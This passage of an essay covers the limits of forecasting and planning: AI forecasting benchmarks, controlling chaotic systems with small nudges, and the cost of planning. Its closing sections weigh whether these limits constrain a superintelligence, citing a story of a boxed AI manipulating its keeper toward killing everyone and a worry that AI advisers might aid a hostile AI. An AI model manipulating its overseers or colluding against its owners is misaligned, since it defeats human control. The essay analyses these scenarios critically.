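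AI systems caught up sooner than that, matching superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models and retrieves recent news. If it and the superforecasters were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). On the market questions, it ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

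The main weakness of this comparison is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has had to adjust statistically for how hard each set was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the AI systems are being compared with the superforecasters' past performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

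Another criticism is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for each market question, so an entrant can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of results up to 11 August, found that 442 entrants had done worse than the price and that none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. The analysis corrects for the number of entrants. Without that correction, if 500 entrants were exactly as good as the price, about 25 would appear to beat it at the usual 5% threshold. Their parity on these questions may therefore show that neither Cassi's system nor the superforecasters' median adds much to the information in the market price.

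People have made money by betting on AI forecasts. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the company FutureSearch put $100,000 into bets on the prediction market Kalshi where its AI disagreed with the price, and gained 6% between June and September 2026. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, but it is weak evidence of skill because in a market with many customers, some will win spectacularly by luck.

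People and AI systems compete on the same live questions in tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of the AI models and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered a four-month season and included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on the system. But the cup's human entrants may not be the world's best forecasters, and a few questions can decide a single tournament.

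### Answers that leak into the test

Testing AI on questions whose answers are already known would give researchers results much faster, but the answers may be in the model's training data. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) deals with this by asking only about events after each model's knowledge cutoff and supplying short news summaries selected by publication date.

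Systems that search the web can still come across the answer to a past question. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of claims about AI forecasting, discusses AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, slightly better than the superforecasters' median of 0.111. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results, but the share of forecasts affected could be larger because one forecast can draw on many results. Leaks would account for the whole gap between the two scores if they turned ordinary answers into perfect ones on 3% of the questions. The developers also ran a live test on 64 markets, which they acknowledged was too few to tell their system from the market consensus.

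ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup avoid the problem because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts come in. Researchers then have to wait for the outcomes, which is practical for four months but much less so for 25 years.

### How much remains to be predicted

If AI systems keep improving, their scores will eventually approach the part of the Brier score that no forecaster can remove. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a blog post from August 2026, estimates that Metaculus's professionals beat constant guesses of 50% by 0.13 points, which implies a score of about 0.12. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of the odds would get the same score if every event had a true probability of 14% or 86%. But the professionals might instead be missing a lot of information, and we can't tell which is the case from the score alone.

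In a 2010 study, prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film revenues by only 3% to 6%, which suggests that the limit may be close. An Astral Codex Ten post replies that sports leagues match teams evenly to keep games unpredictable, whereas many political questions have lopsided odds. It gives AI about a 70% chance of far surpassing the best human forecasters.

The usual forecasting methods have worked poorly for AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Even well-calibrated forecasters should see 5% events happen one time in 20, and the misses may all come from a single mistake about the general pace of progress. But historical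 base rates are also a poor starting point when the rate is rising.

### Forecasts scored after 5, 10 and 25 years

Old long-range predictions are plentiful, but few can be scored. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how much to trust its own long-range forecasts, found that most old ones gave no probabilities and many were too vague to check. One vague forecast, from 1964, was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of more than 400 long-range forecasts, which scored even some precise ones incorrectly. A 1975 forecast correctly described the space-communication stations that would exist in 1985, but the study counted it as wrong by 13 years because those stations had already existed in 1972.

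The best direct evidence comes from questions that Tetlock put to 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last of them came due in 2022. The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate column shows the score for always giving the frequency that turned out to be correct, which nobody could have known at the time.

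| Question and horizon | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was half that of forecasts using the base rate. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. So Kahneman and Klein's claim is too strong if it covers every long-term political question.

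The border forecasts support them more. Expertise made no difference, and the forecasters' advantage over the base rate shrank from about a third at five years to about a tenth at 25 years.

Even the nuclear result rests on little evidence. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status during the period. India had already exploded a device in 1974, and the other two were obvious candidates. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, and they consider it far-fetched that anyone could name a US president 25 years in advance. The study also had only four nuclear experts in the 1988 group and 11 in the 1997 group, and they spent about a minute on each country.

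The study also tested whether people gave consistent probabilities for short and long periods. If an event has probability f in each of T independent periods, the probability that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 20% chance in five years therefore becomes 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. The forecasters gave higher estimates for longer periods, but usually not high enough, as though they were staying close to their first figure. Nuclear experts came closest to the formula. An AI system could easily do this arithmetic, but it would still need a good value for f and a reason to think that f will stay the same.

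### Why short-range scores do not certify long-range odds

Calibration is specific to a forecaster and a type of question. A record of good four-month forecasts is evidence about further four-month forecasts, as long as the same sorts of things keep happening. Over several decades, base rates may shift and causes absent from past cases may appear. Short-range scores would not reveal this problem in advance, because a forecaster who relied on the old rates would look well calibrated until the change.

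Feedback on long-range forecasts also comes too slowly to learn from. Someone who makes 25-year forecasts at 30 gets the first results at 55. Forecasts made together cover the same 25 years, so one great war or depression could ruin hundreds of them at once.

Rare catastrophes are the extreme case. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the non-experts put it at 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. But if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of 25 years without nuclear use. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the world was safe or lucky, and that a war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking.

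They recommend a logarithmic score for such dangers. If the event happens, the score is −ln(f), where f is the forecast probability, so a forecaster who had said 0.1% would score 6.9 and one who had said 1% would score 4.6. Their Brier scores would be 0.998 and 0.980, which are nearly the same even though one forecaster thought the event ten times more likely. But even the logarithmic score can't distinguish the two forecasters until a catastrophe happens.

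AI might partly avoid the wait to see whether long-range forecasts come true. Astral Codex Ten suggests removing all information about recent events from a model and having it forecast them. If a model contained no information from after 1990, for example, researchers could score its 25-year forecasts immediately. They would have to be sure that no later information had leaked in, and they would still have only one history to score against. AI forecasters are still too new for anyone to have tested them rigorously even over several years.

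### Forecasts that change what they predict

Tournament entrants forecast events they can hardly influence, whereas a planner wants to know what will happen if it takes one action instead of another. AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in 2025. About a year later, experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

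Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the planner's question. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of whether the US economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer could be yes because voters turn to the Democrats when the economy is already bad, even if the victory itself does no harm. To isolate the victory's effect, a forecaster would have to compare the same world with and without it, but only one of those worlds will exist.

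When people act on a forecast, the outcome also stops being a good test of it. Suppose a forecaster gives a bank run a 40% chance, the government responds by guaranteeing all deposits, and no run follows. The forecast may have been right and the guarantee prevented the run, or there may never have been any danger. The forecast's Brier score is 0.16 in both cases. A planner powerful enough to reshape an economy would face this problem with most of its important forecasts, and its own actions would make past base rates less relevant.

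The Forecasting Research Institute is studying causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like, so they can observe the range of outcomes with and without the change. This makes forward sampling possible again, but only because the game is a program that researchers can run.

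## Steering chaotic systems: planning with feedback instead of long forecasts

Someone who can act on a system may not need to know where it will be in a year if they can see where it is now and correct its course. Chaos can even help, because tiny corrections have large effects, just as tiny disturbances do. Ott and Spano (1995), in *Controlling Chaos*, call it a paradox that the sensitivity ruling out long-range prediction also makes it possible to control the system with very small pushes.

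### Holding a chaotic system near an unstable orbit

The standard method comes from an earlier paper also called *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990). A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which its state keeps approaching and leaving. The controller picks one of these orbits and makes it stable.

1. Watch the system for a while, find some short periodic orbits and choose the one that serves the purpose best.
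2. Measure how quickly the state moves away from that orbit, and how much a slight change in some adjustable parameter moves it.
3. Wait until the state happens to come close to the orbit.
4. Change the parameter by just enough to send the state back towards the orbit.
5. Measure again, work out a new nudge and repeat.

The controller does not need the system's equations, because it can carry out the first two steps using a long record of a single measured quantity.

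The logistic map, f(x) = ax(1 − x), is a simple example. When a is 3.9 the map is chaotic, but it has a fixed point at 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.7436, where x would stay if it landed there exactly. If x is a small distance d above the fixed point, the next value is about 1.9d below it, so the distance nearly doubles with each step. Raising a by a small amount c raises the next value by about 0.19c. The two effects cancel if c is about 10d.

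Suppose the controller may change a by at most 0.05, or 1.3%. That is enough to cancel a distance of 0.005, so the controller leaves a at 3.9 until x falls between 0.7386 and 0.7486. If x visited every part of the interval from 0 to 1 equally often, the wait would average about 100 steps. The table shows what happens after x reaches 0.7466.

| Step | x without control | x with control | Controller's choice of a for the next step |
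|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7466 | 0.7466 | 3.9300 |
| 1 | 0.7378 | 0.7435 | 3.8992 |
| 2 | 0.7544 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |
| 3 | 0.7226 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |
| 4 | 0.7817 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |
| 5 | 0.6654 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |

Without nudges, x would stay in that narrow range for 1,000 steps only if it started within about 10^-281 of the fixed point. A controller that nudges x only has to measure it to within a thousandth at each step. The controller also never uses the map's long-run distribution, so it doesn't matter that for some values of a, no program can compute that distribution.

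The controller could instead hold x on a cycle that alternates between 0.897 and 0.359, or on one of many longer cycles, with equally small nudges. Ott and colleagues regard this choice of cycles as a major advantage of chaos. At a = 3.2, by contrast, the map settles into a stable cycle. Raising a by 0.05 there moves each of the cycle's two values by less than 0.02, and no small nudge can do much more. But even in a chaotic system, small nudges can only select from behaviour the system already has.

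Smaller nudges also mean a longer wait. On the logistic map, cutting the largest permitted nudge to a tenth makes the average wait about ten times longer. Ott and colleagues tested their method on the Hénon map, a chaotic system with two variables. For that map, their formula gives a wait about 15 times longer after the same reduction.

Random noise can push the state too far from its target for the controller to correct. In the example, the controller can correct a kick of 0.003 at the next step, but after a kick of 0.02 it has to wait for x to come back within range by chance. In Ott and colleagues' noisy simulations, the state stayed near its target most of the time, with occasional bursts away from it that became rarer as the noise weakened.

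If the goal is only to avoid a certain region, the corrections can be smaller than the disturbances. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) gives an example using Lorenz's three-variable model of convection, with disturbances of up to 0.080 and corrections of up to 0.055. The controller moves the state to the nearest point of a "safe set" instead of cancelling each disturbance. The set is chosen so that after any permitted disturbance, a permitted correction can bring the state back into it.

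### A cheap route to a comet

NASA launched the spacecraft ISEE-3 in 1978 and placed it near a balance point between the Earth and the Sun. Orbits there are unstable, so a small push can eventually take a spacecraft a long way. In 1982 NASA decided to send ISEE-3 to the comet Giacobini-Zinner.

On 10 June 1982 the controllers began a series of 15 small burns to move the craft towards a similar balance point near the Moon, according to daviddarling.info's *International Cometary Explorer*. HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner* lists 37 engine manoeuvres and five lunar flybys over 18 months. The craft passed the comet in September 1985, about 70 million kilometres from Earth, becoming the first spacecraft to visit one. *Using chaos to guide a spacecraft to the Moon* (2000) describes the mission as saving fuel by using the sensitivity of motion under the gravity of several bodies.

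Drew Ex Machina's *ICE the first comet flyby* reports that ISEE-3 still had 75% of its original 91 kilograms of fuel at the end of its main mission, though some accounts describe it as almost out of fuel.

Close to the Moon, a small error in a spacecraft's position can greatly change the direction in which it leaves, while in orbit around the Sun, far from any planet, errors grow much more slowly. *The 2014 Earth return of the ISEE-3/ICE spacecraft* (2015) describes how manoeuvres in 1986 aimed the craft at a lunar flyby on 10 August 2014. The craft returned to Earth's vicinity that year. The controllers could therefore rely on frequent corrections where errors grew fast and on a long forecast where they grew slowly.

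### Keeping the Lorenz model on one side

The plot of the Lorenz model's states looks like a butterfly. The state circles one wing, then switches to the other at irregular times. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tried to keep the state on one wing using nudges much smaller than the measurement errors.

They treated one run of the model as nature and hid its true state from the controller. Every eight time steps, the controller received a measurement of each variable with a typical error of 1.4. It combined these measurements with three forecasts to estimate the state to within about 0.32, then extended the forecasts. If any switched wings, it used the difference between one that switched and one that didn't to set the direction of its nudges at the next seven steps; random nudges did not work.

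A run succeeded if the state stayed on one wing for 8,000 steps, or about 107 loops. Miyoshi and Sun made 40 runs for each combination of nudge size and forecast length. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of an intervention strategy* (Nagai, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the success rates, some of which are below.

| Forecast length | Nudge of 0.02 | Nudge of 0.03 | Nudge of 0.05 | Nudge of 0.1 | Nudge of 0.5 |
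|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 loops | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 2.5 loops | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 25% | 17.5% |
| 3 loops | 0% | 5% | 55% | 80% | 20% |
| 4 loops | 5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 52.5% |

With forecasts of four loops, nudges of 0.03, about 2% of the typical measurement error, worked in 39 of 40 runs. Errors in the Lorenz model grow at an average rate of about 0.9 per unit of time. Four loops last three units, so errors grow about 15-fold, from 0.32 to around 5, which leaves the forecasts rough but still informative. Over the full 80 units of a run, errors would grow by a factor of about 10^31, making a single forecast impossible, so the controller used a thousand short ones.

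Many of the small nudges were too weak to prevent a switch on their own, but their effects must have accumulated, because control became much less successful when Miyoshi and Sun left these nudges out. They could identify such nudges only by looking ahead in the run they had hidden from the controller, so a real controller could not have distinguished them from the others. But nudges of 0.5 are larger than the distance the state travels in a typical step, and nudges of that size did harm when they were made in response to false alarms.

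Stronger actions can make up for shorter forecasts. Nagai and colleagues used model predictive control, an engineering method that searches for the sequence of nudges with the best predicted result, applies the first few, and searches again. With nudges of 0.4, it succeeded in all 40 runs using forecasts of only a quarter of a loop. With nudges of 0.05 or less, it never succeeded with forecasts that short.

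### Trying it on a simulated cyclone

Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used small nudges to avoid extreme events in a model with 40 variables. Sawada (2024), in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems*, then adapted a method that weather centres use to correct their forecasts using new observations. The controller feeds in the desired outcome in place of a real observation, and the method calculates the smallest change to the present state that would make this outcome likely.

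*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a simulated cyclone in a realistic atmospheric model. Every hour for three days, the controller ran 100 one-hour forecasts and could then remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 kilometres of the storm's centre. The goal was to weaken the storm by raising the lowest pressure in that layer from 955 to 960 hectopascals.

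Sawada and colleagues ran the experiment six times, each time restricting the controller to a smaller set of locations. The storm weakened in every run except the most restricted one. The most useful locations were about 250 kilometres from the centre, where drier air weakened the tall clouds around the eye. Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, whereas an earlier study found that cooling the ocean surface would require covering about 100,000 square kilometres.

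These nudges are still enormous by human standards. Removing half a gram of vapour from each kilogram of air in a layer 500 metres deep, over 1,000 square kilometres, would take out nearly 300,000 tonnes of water. Sawada and colleagues estimate that this would require cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%, in places that change from hour to hour. Between 1962 and 1981, the US Project Stormfury tried to weaken real hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them, but could not confirm any effect.

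The simulation also made control easier than it would be in reality. The same model produced both the simulated weather and the forecasts, so there was no model error, and the controller had accurate readings from every second point of the model's grid. Six runs with one storm are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and Sawada and colleagues leave that estimate for later work.

Other researchers are looking for faster ways to find good interventions. Higuchi, Nagai and colleagues (2025) found that Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past trials to choose the next one, worked better than the alternatives they tested, particularly when there were many quantities to adjust. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) searches for interventions using AI weather models instead of physics-based models, which take a lot of computing. However,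 Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that tiny differences grow too slowly in standard AI weather models, so these models may underestimate the effect of a small intervention.

### The cost of finding the best policy

All these controllers follow rules that happen to work well. Finding the best rule is a separate problem, which researchers usually describe as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, and the planner chooses an action. The state and action determine an immediate reward and the probability of each next state. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the planner wants the policy with the highest expected total reward.

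If the planner can list all the states and always knows the current one, dynamic programming solves the problem efficiently. It begins with the final step, where the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. It then works backwards one step at a time, adding each action's immediate reward to the average value of the states that may follow. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this takes about a billion multiplications, or a few seconds on an ordinary computer.

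Planning is much harder if part of the state is hidden. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning over a finite horizon is then PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the planner observes nothing, the problem is NP-complete.

A game based on the 3-SAT puzzle shows why. One of the puzzle's rules is secretly picked at random, then the switches are set one at a time, alternately by the planner and at random. The planner sees how every switch is set and wins if the secret rule holds at the end. A planner who knew the rule would need to consider only three switches, but one who doesn't can be certain of winning only with a strategy that satisfies every rule, however the random switches are set. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is the two-player version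 of the puzzle, which is PSPACE-complete. If the planner sets all the switches and sees nothing, the game is ordinary 3-SAT.

The game is hard because the planner's best move can depend on everything seen so far, and 50 random switches have about 10^15 possible histories. With 100 switches and 400 rules, the game needs only about 80,000 states, each recording the secret rule, the next switch and whether the rule already holds. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also concluded that even with unlimited computing in advance, the planner probably could not get an optimal policy that runs efficiently.

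Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that planning is undecidable when the state is partly hidden and the horizon is unlimited, meaning that no program can always tell whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. A program could in principle try every plan up to a fixed length, but without a limit there is always a longer plan left to try.

### Sampling the possible futures

Dynamic programming is also impractical when a fully visible system has too many states to list. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, found a planning method whose running time does not depend on the number of states. It uses only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state.

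The planner simulates each of k actions C times from the current state. It does the same from each resulting state, and so on for H steps. It then works back from the end, averaging over the samples for each action and keeping the action with the highest average. Finally, it takes the best first action in the real system, observes the new state and starts again.

The tree has about (kC)^H final branches. Suppose there are two actions and the planner takes ten samples of each, using a simulator that runs a billion times a second.

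| Steps ahead | Simulator calls | Time for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 million | 0.003 seconds |
| 10 | 11 trillion | 3 hours |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.5 billion years |

These times are the same for a system with a thousand states and one with 2^1000. Ten samples are far too few for the guarantee that Kearns and colleagues prove. If a planner gives each step half the weight of the one before and accepts a loss of 5% of the largest possible total, their formulas require looking nine steps ahead with about 27 million samples per action, or more than 10^69 simulator calls.

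Kearns and colleagues suggest taking fewer samples at deeper levels, which reduces the running time to its square root and roughly doubles how far ahead a planner can look in the same time. But they also proved that no method that has only a simulator can avoid exponential growth in running time. For example, a planner might face 100 left-or-right choices in a row, with a reward at only one of the 2^100 possible ends. Nothing along the way indicates where the reward is, so the planner can only try one end after another.

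Feedback saves so much computing because it replaces one long search with many short ones. In the example, making 1,000 decisions while looking five steps ahead each time takes 3.4 billion simulator calls, or about three seconds. A single search 1,000 steps deep would take about 10^1301 calls. The short searches are a good substitute only if an action's important consequences show up within five steps, or if the planner has another way to judge the states it reaches.

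Another way to reduce computation is to choose from a limited list of policies. By the formula used for pinball, about 53,000 simulated runs per policy are enough to score 1,000 policies to within one percentage point each, with 95% confidence in all the scores at once. The policy with the highest score is then at most two points worse than the best on the list, though the planner still has to put a good policy on the list. This works even if much of the state is hidden, because each policy uses only what the planner can observe. Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, extend the idea to infinite lists of policies, if the policies are not too complicated, and reuse the same simulated runs for many of them.

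### When feedback can replace foresight

Measurements have to arrive before errors outgrow the available corrections. In the logistic example, an error of 0.001 in a reading grows to about 0.007 in three steps, which is more than the controller can correct. If a system moves too fast for the controller to measure it, calculate a nudge and apply it in time, the controller can calculate the nudge a cycle or more in advance. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) does this for the Hénon map. Calculating the nudge earlier gives the measurement error longer to grow.

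The actions must also take effect quickly. A central bank can measure inflation every month, but if a change in interest rates takes a year or more to affect prices, the bank has to act on a forecast of next year's economy.

The controller also needs a model, but only of how the system responds near its present state, and that model can be quite inaccurate. In the logistic example, x still gets closer to the fixed point if each nudge is up to 50% too large or too small. Feedback therefore tolerates model error much better than a long forecast, in which such errors accumulate. However, a controller that got the direction of the response wrong would push x away from the fixed point faster than x would move away without control.

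A local model can also miss side effects. In *Controlling chaos may induce new attractors in an optical device* (1995), Gavrielides, Alsing and colleagues applied the 1990 method to the logistic map as a model of a laser, and found that the control itself created a new fixed point. Miyoshi and Sun warn that weather control would need extensive checks for harmful consequences, along with social, ethical and legal agreement.

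Finally, a controller must be able to recover from failures. If noise pushes the logistic map away from its target, the controller only has to wait about another 100 steps. A success rate of 39 in 40 is excellent for the Lorenz model, but it would be poor for preventing nuclear war, because there may be no chance to try again after a failure.

Some one-shot decisions are still manageable. On 22 December 1983, ISEE-3 passed just 120 kilometres above the Moon on its last lunar flyby. The Christian Science Monitor's *NASA craft to rendezvous with a comet* describes this as leaving little room between a crash and a wrong trajectory. NASA could not repeat the flyby, but the laws of gravity are known very precisely, and controllers had been able to correct the approach using earlier burns and flybys. Someone deciding whether to dam a particular valley has neither advantage to the same degree. They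 can adjust the water level every day once the dam is built, but they have to choose the valley using estimated odds.

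## What this implies for a superintelligent planner

Some stories about superintelligence involve plans that can't work because they require almost perfect foresight and depend at some point on a chaotic system. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes one in which a machine locked in a box makes a remark that slightly alters its keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending in factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts adds that few people's worries about AI rest on a story like this. The more serious disagreement is over how much foresight a planner needs to outdo people, and whether greater intelligence can supply it.

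### Lawrence on the limits of intelligence

Lawrence compares intelligence with the precision of machine tools. Once people had tools that could make better tools, precision soon passed what the human hand could achieve, but physical limits kept it from growing forever. Lawrence expects intelligence to level off too, because decisions depend on forecasts and every forecast becomes useless beyond some horizon. Nobody yet knows where the limit is. Lawrence tends to agree with Bostrom that it lies far above human ability, so the argument doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be weak.

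Lawrence thinks this implies that a superintelligence would be cautious. The ancient Greek sceptic Aenesidemus recommended suspending judgement when the truth is uncertain, which Lawrence takes to mean refraining from action. A machine that understood the limits of its forecasts would often wait instead of pursuing a single goal with complete confidence.

Lawrence returned to the subject in January 2026 with *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Lawrence points out that Laplace used this being only as a contrast, to explain why people, whose knowledge is limited, need probability. The being would need complete laws, complete data and enough computation. Some computations are irreducible, meaning that there is no faster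 way to get the result than to run every step. Lawrence extends the idea to laws and data, and asks whether proving any of the three irreducible would yield an impossibility theorem for intelligences like Laplace's. He answers "I don't know", and describes the mathematics so far as only suggestive.

Even if someone proved such a theorem, it might hardly constrain a planner. Rojas and Yampolsky's impossibility theorem about the logistic map, for example, still allows rough answers to be computed. To limit a superintelligent planner's power, a theorem would also have to rule out rough answers to problems that the planner can't avoid.

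### Heninger and Johnson on low ceilings

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Aysja Johnson limit the planner's computing power and memory only by the laws of physics, so any task it can't do is also impossible for a weaker planner. They then ask how much headroom various skills have, meaning the gap between human performance and the best possible. Tic-tac-toe has almost none, because people already play it perfectly. A very hard task may also have little, if even a superintelligence would do badly at it. They say that such a task has a low ceiling, and argue that predicting a chaotic system is one.

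AI Impacts compares tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball. Most people learn to force a draw at tic-tac-toe as children. Chess left plenty of room to improve on human play, and computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, no player, however intelligent, can plan a shot that depends on more than a few bounces. A machine could still beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

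Heninger and Johnson accept that a planner can often predict the odds in a chaotic system even when it can't predict the outcome, but they describe two exceptions. The odds themselves may drift unpredictably, or the system may settle into one of several patterns with different odds, depending on how it starts. They think some of this may happen in human brains, where researchers have found chaos in single neurons and in small networks. A superintelligence that can't predict how someone will respond to a message will find that person harder to manipulate.

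According to AI Impacts, errors in the chaotic activity of neurons typically grow by a factor of about 2.7 in less than a second. Even a copy of a brain accurate to one part in a billion would therefore stop matching the original's neural activity within about 21 seconds. But Heninger and Johnson say how much this chaos affects what people do is an open question. Much of human behaviour is predictable, such as whether someone will turn up for work tomorrow.

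Influencing a crowd is also much easier than predicting each person in it. Suppose an advertisement raises the chance that someone buys a product from 2% to 3%. If a million people see it and decide independently, it brings in about 10,000 extra buyers, and chance would usually change the total by only a few hundred. The advertiser gets this result without knowing who the extra buyers will be. Chaos in the brain is a better defence against a plan that depends on one particular person, such as the keeper of the machine in the box.

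### Barak and Edelman on the advantage over humans

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman focus more on how far a planner can outperform people than on how well it can plan. They expect AI to surpass humans at programming, hacking and parts of science. People can judge such work soon after it is finished, but a strategy for a company or a country may take years to judge, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to have a much smaller advantage in that kind of planning.

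Forecasting further ahead at first takes more skill and data. Beyond the prediction horizon, no one can do better than a simple rule, such as quoting the historical average, so extra intelligence doesn't help.

The formula for that horizon gives this argument a definite shape. Suppose again that errors grow at a rate of 1 per day, and that a human can forecast 6.9 days ahead. A machine whose initial error is a thousand times smaller can forecast 13.8 days ahead, so it has an advantage only during a window of length

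(1/λ) ln(human error / machine error).

An extra week of foresight could decide a battle that depends on the weather, but it is no help in planning the next decade.

Barak and Edelman illustrate their view with two companies, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The AI chief executive's special advantage would be in strategies like a queen sacrifice in chess, which may be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies work in a world with so much noise, or that a sensible board would follow one blindly. An AI adviser, by contrast, could explain that selling at a loss should raise the company's market share, and the managers could check whether it did.

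Long-range strategy is likely to be hard to learn. If an AI system in training receives a reward only after 100 steps, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 38,000 will earn a reward. In chess, the system can return to an earlier position and try again, but it can't reset a real company this way.

### What the scores of Swedish executives reveal

Barak and Edelman support their argument with the results of Swedish army entrance tests. Male doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average for all men. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 above, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would come from the top thousandth of the population, about three standard deviations above average.

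The same figures also suggest that intelligence helps, since heads of larger companies scored higher. Those running companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 above average, those running companies with 25 to 249 employees scored 0.6 above, and those running the largest companies scored about as well as lawyers and judges.

Leaders can also have moderate intelligence scores even when intelligence matters a great deal, because other traits matter too. Suppose that success depends equally on ten unrelated traits, including intelligence, and that companies pick the best person in every thousand. The people picked would average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in overall suitability, but only 3.4/√10, or 1.1, in intelligence. Someone 10 standard deviations above average in intelligence and average in everything else would score 10/√10, or 3.2, overall, almost as high as the people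 picked. No data on humans can show whether the benefits of intelligence continue that far.

In the online discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, Edelman accepted that the comparison with chief executives might be its weakest point, but added that a human leader might get the same benefit from AI advisers as from being more intelligent.

That defence assumes the advisers stay on the humans' side. A commenter objected that if AI systems do nearly all the work and don't care about people, they may help a hostile AI instead of resisting it. Another participant expected companies to take precautions, because a disloyal AI system would harm its owner much as a dishonest employee would. Limits on forecasting can't settle whether the advisers would stay loyal, because that is a question about their motives.

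### Whether humans are close to the limit

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, which is partly a reply to Lawrence, accepts that prediction has limits but finds no reason to think humans are near them. The size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of signals in neurons all restrict human intelligence. These restrictions are unrelated to how predictable the world is, so it would be a coincidence if both kinds of limit fell at the same level.

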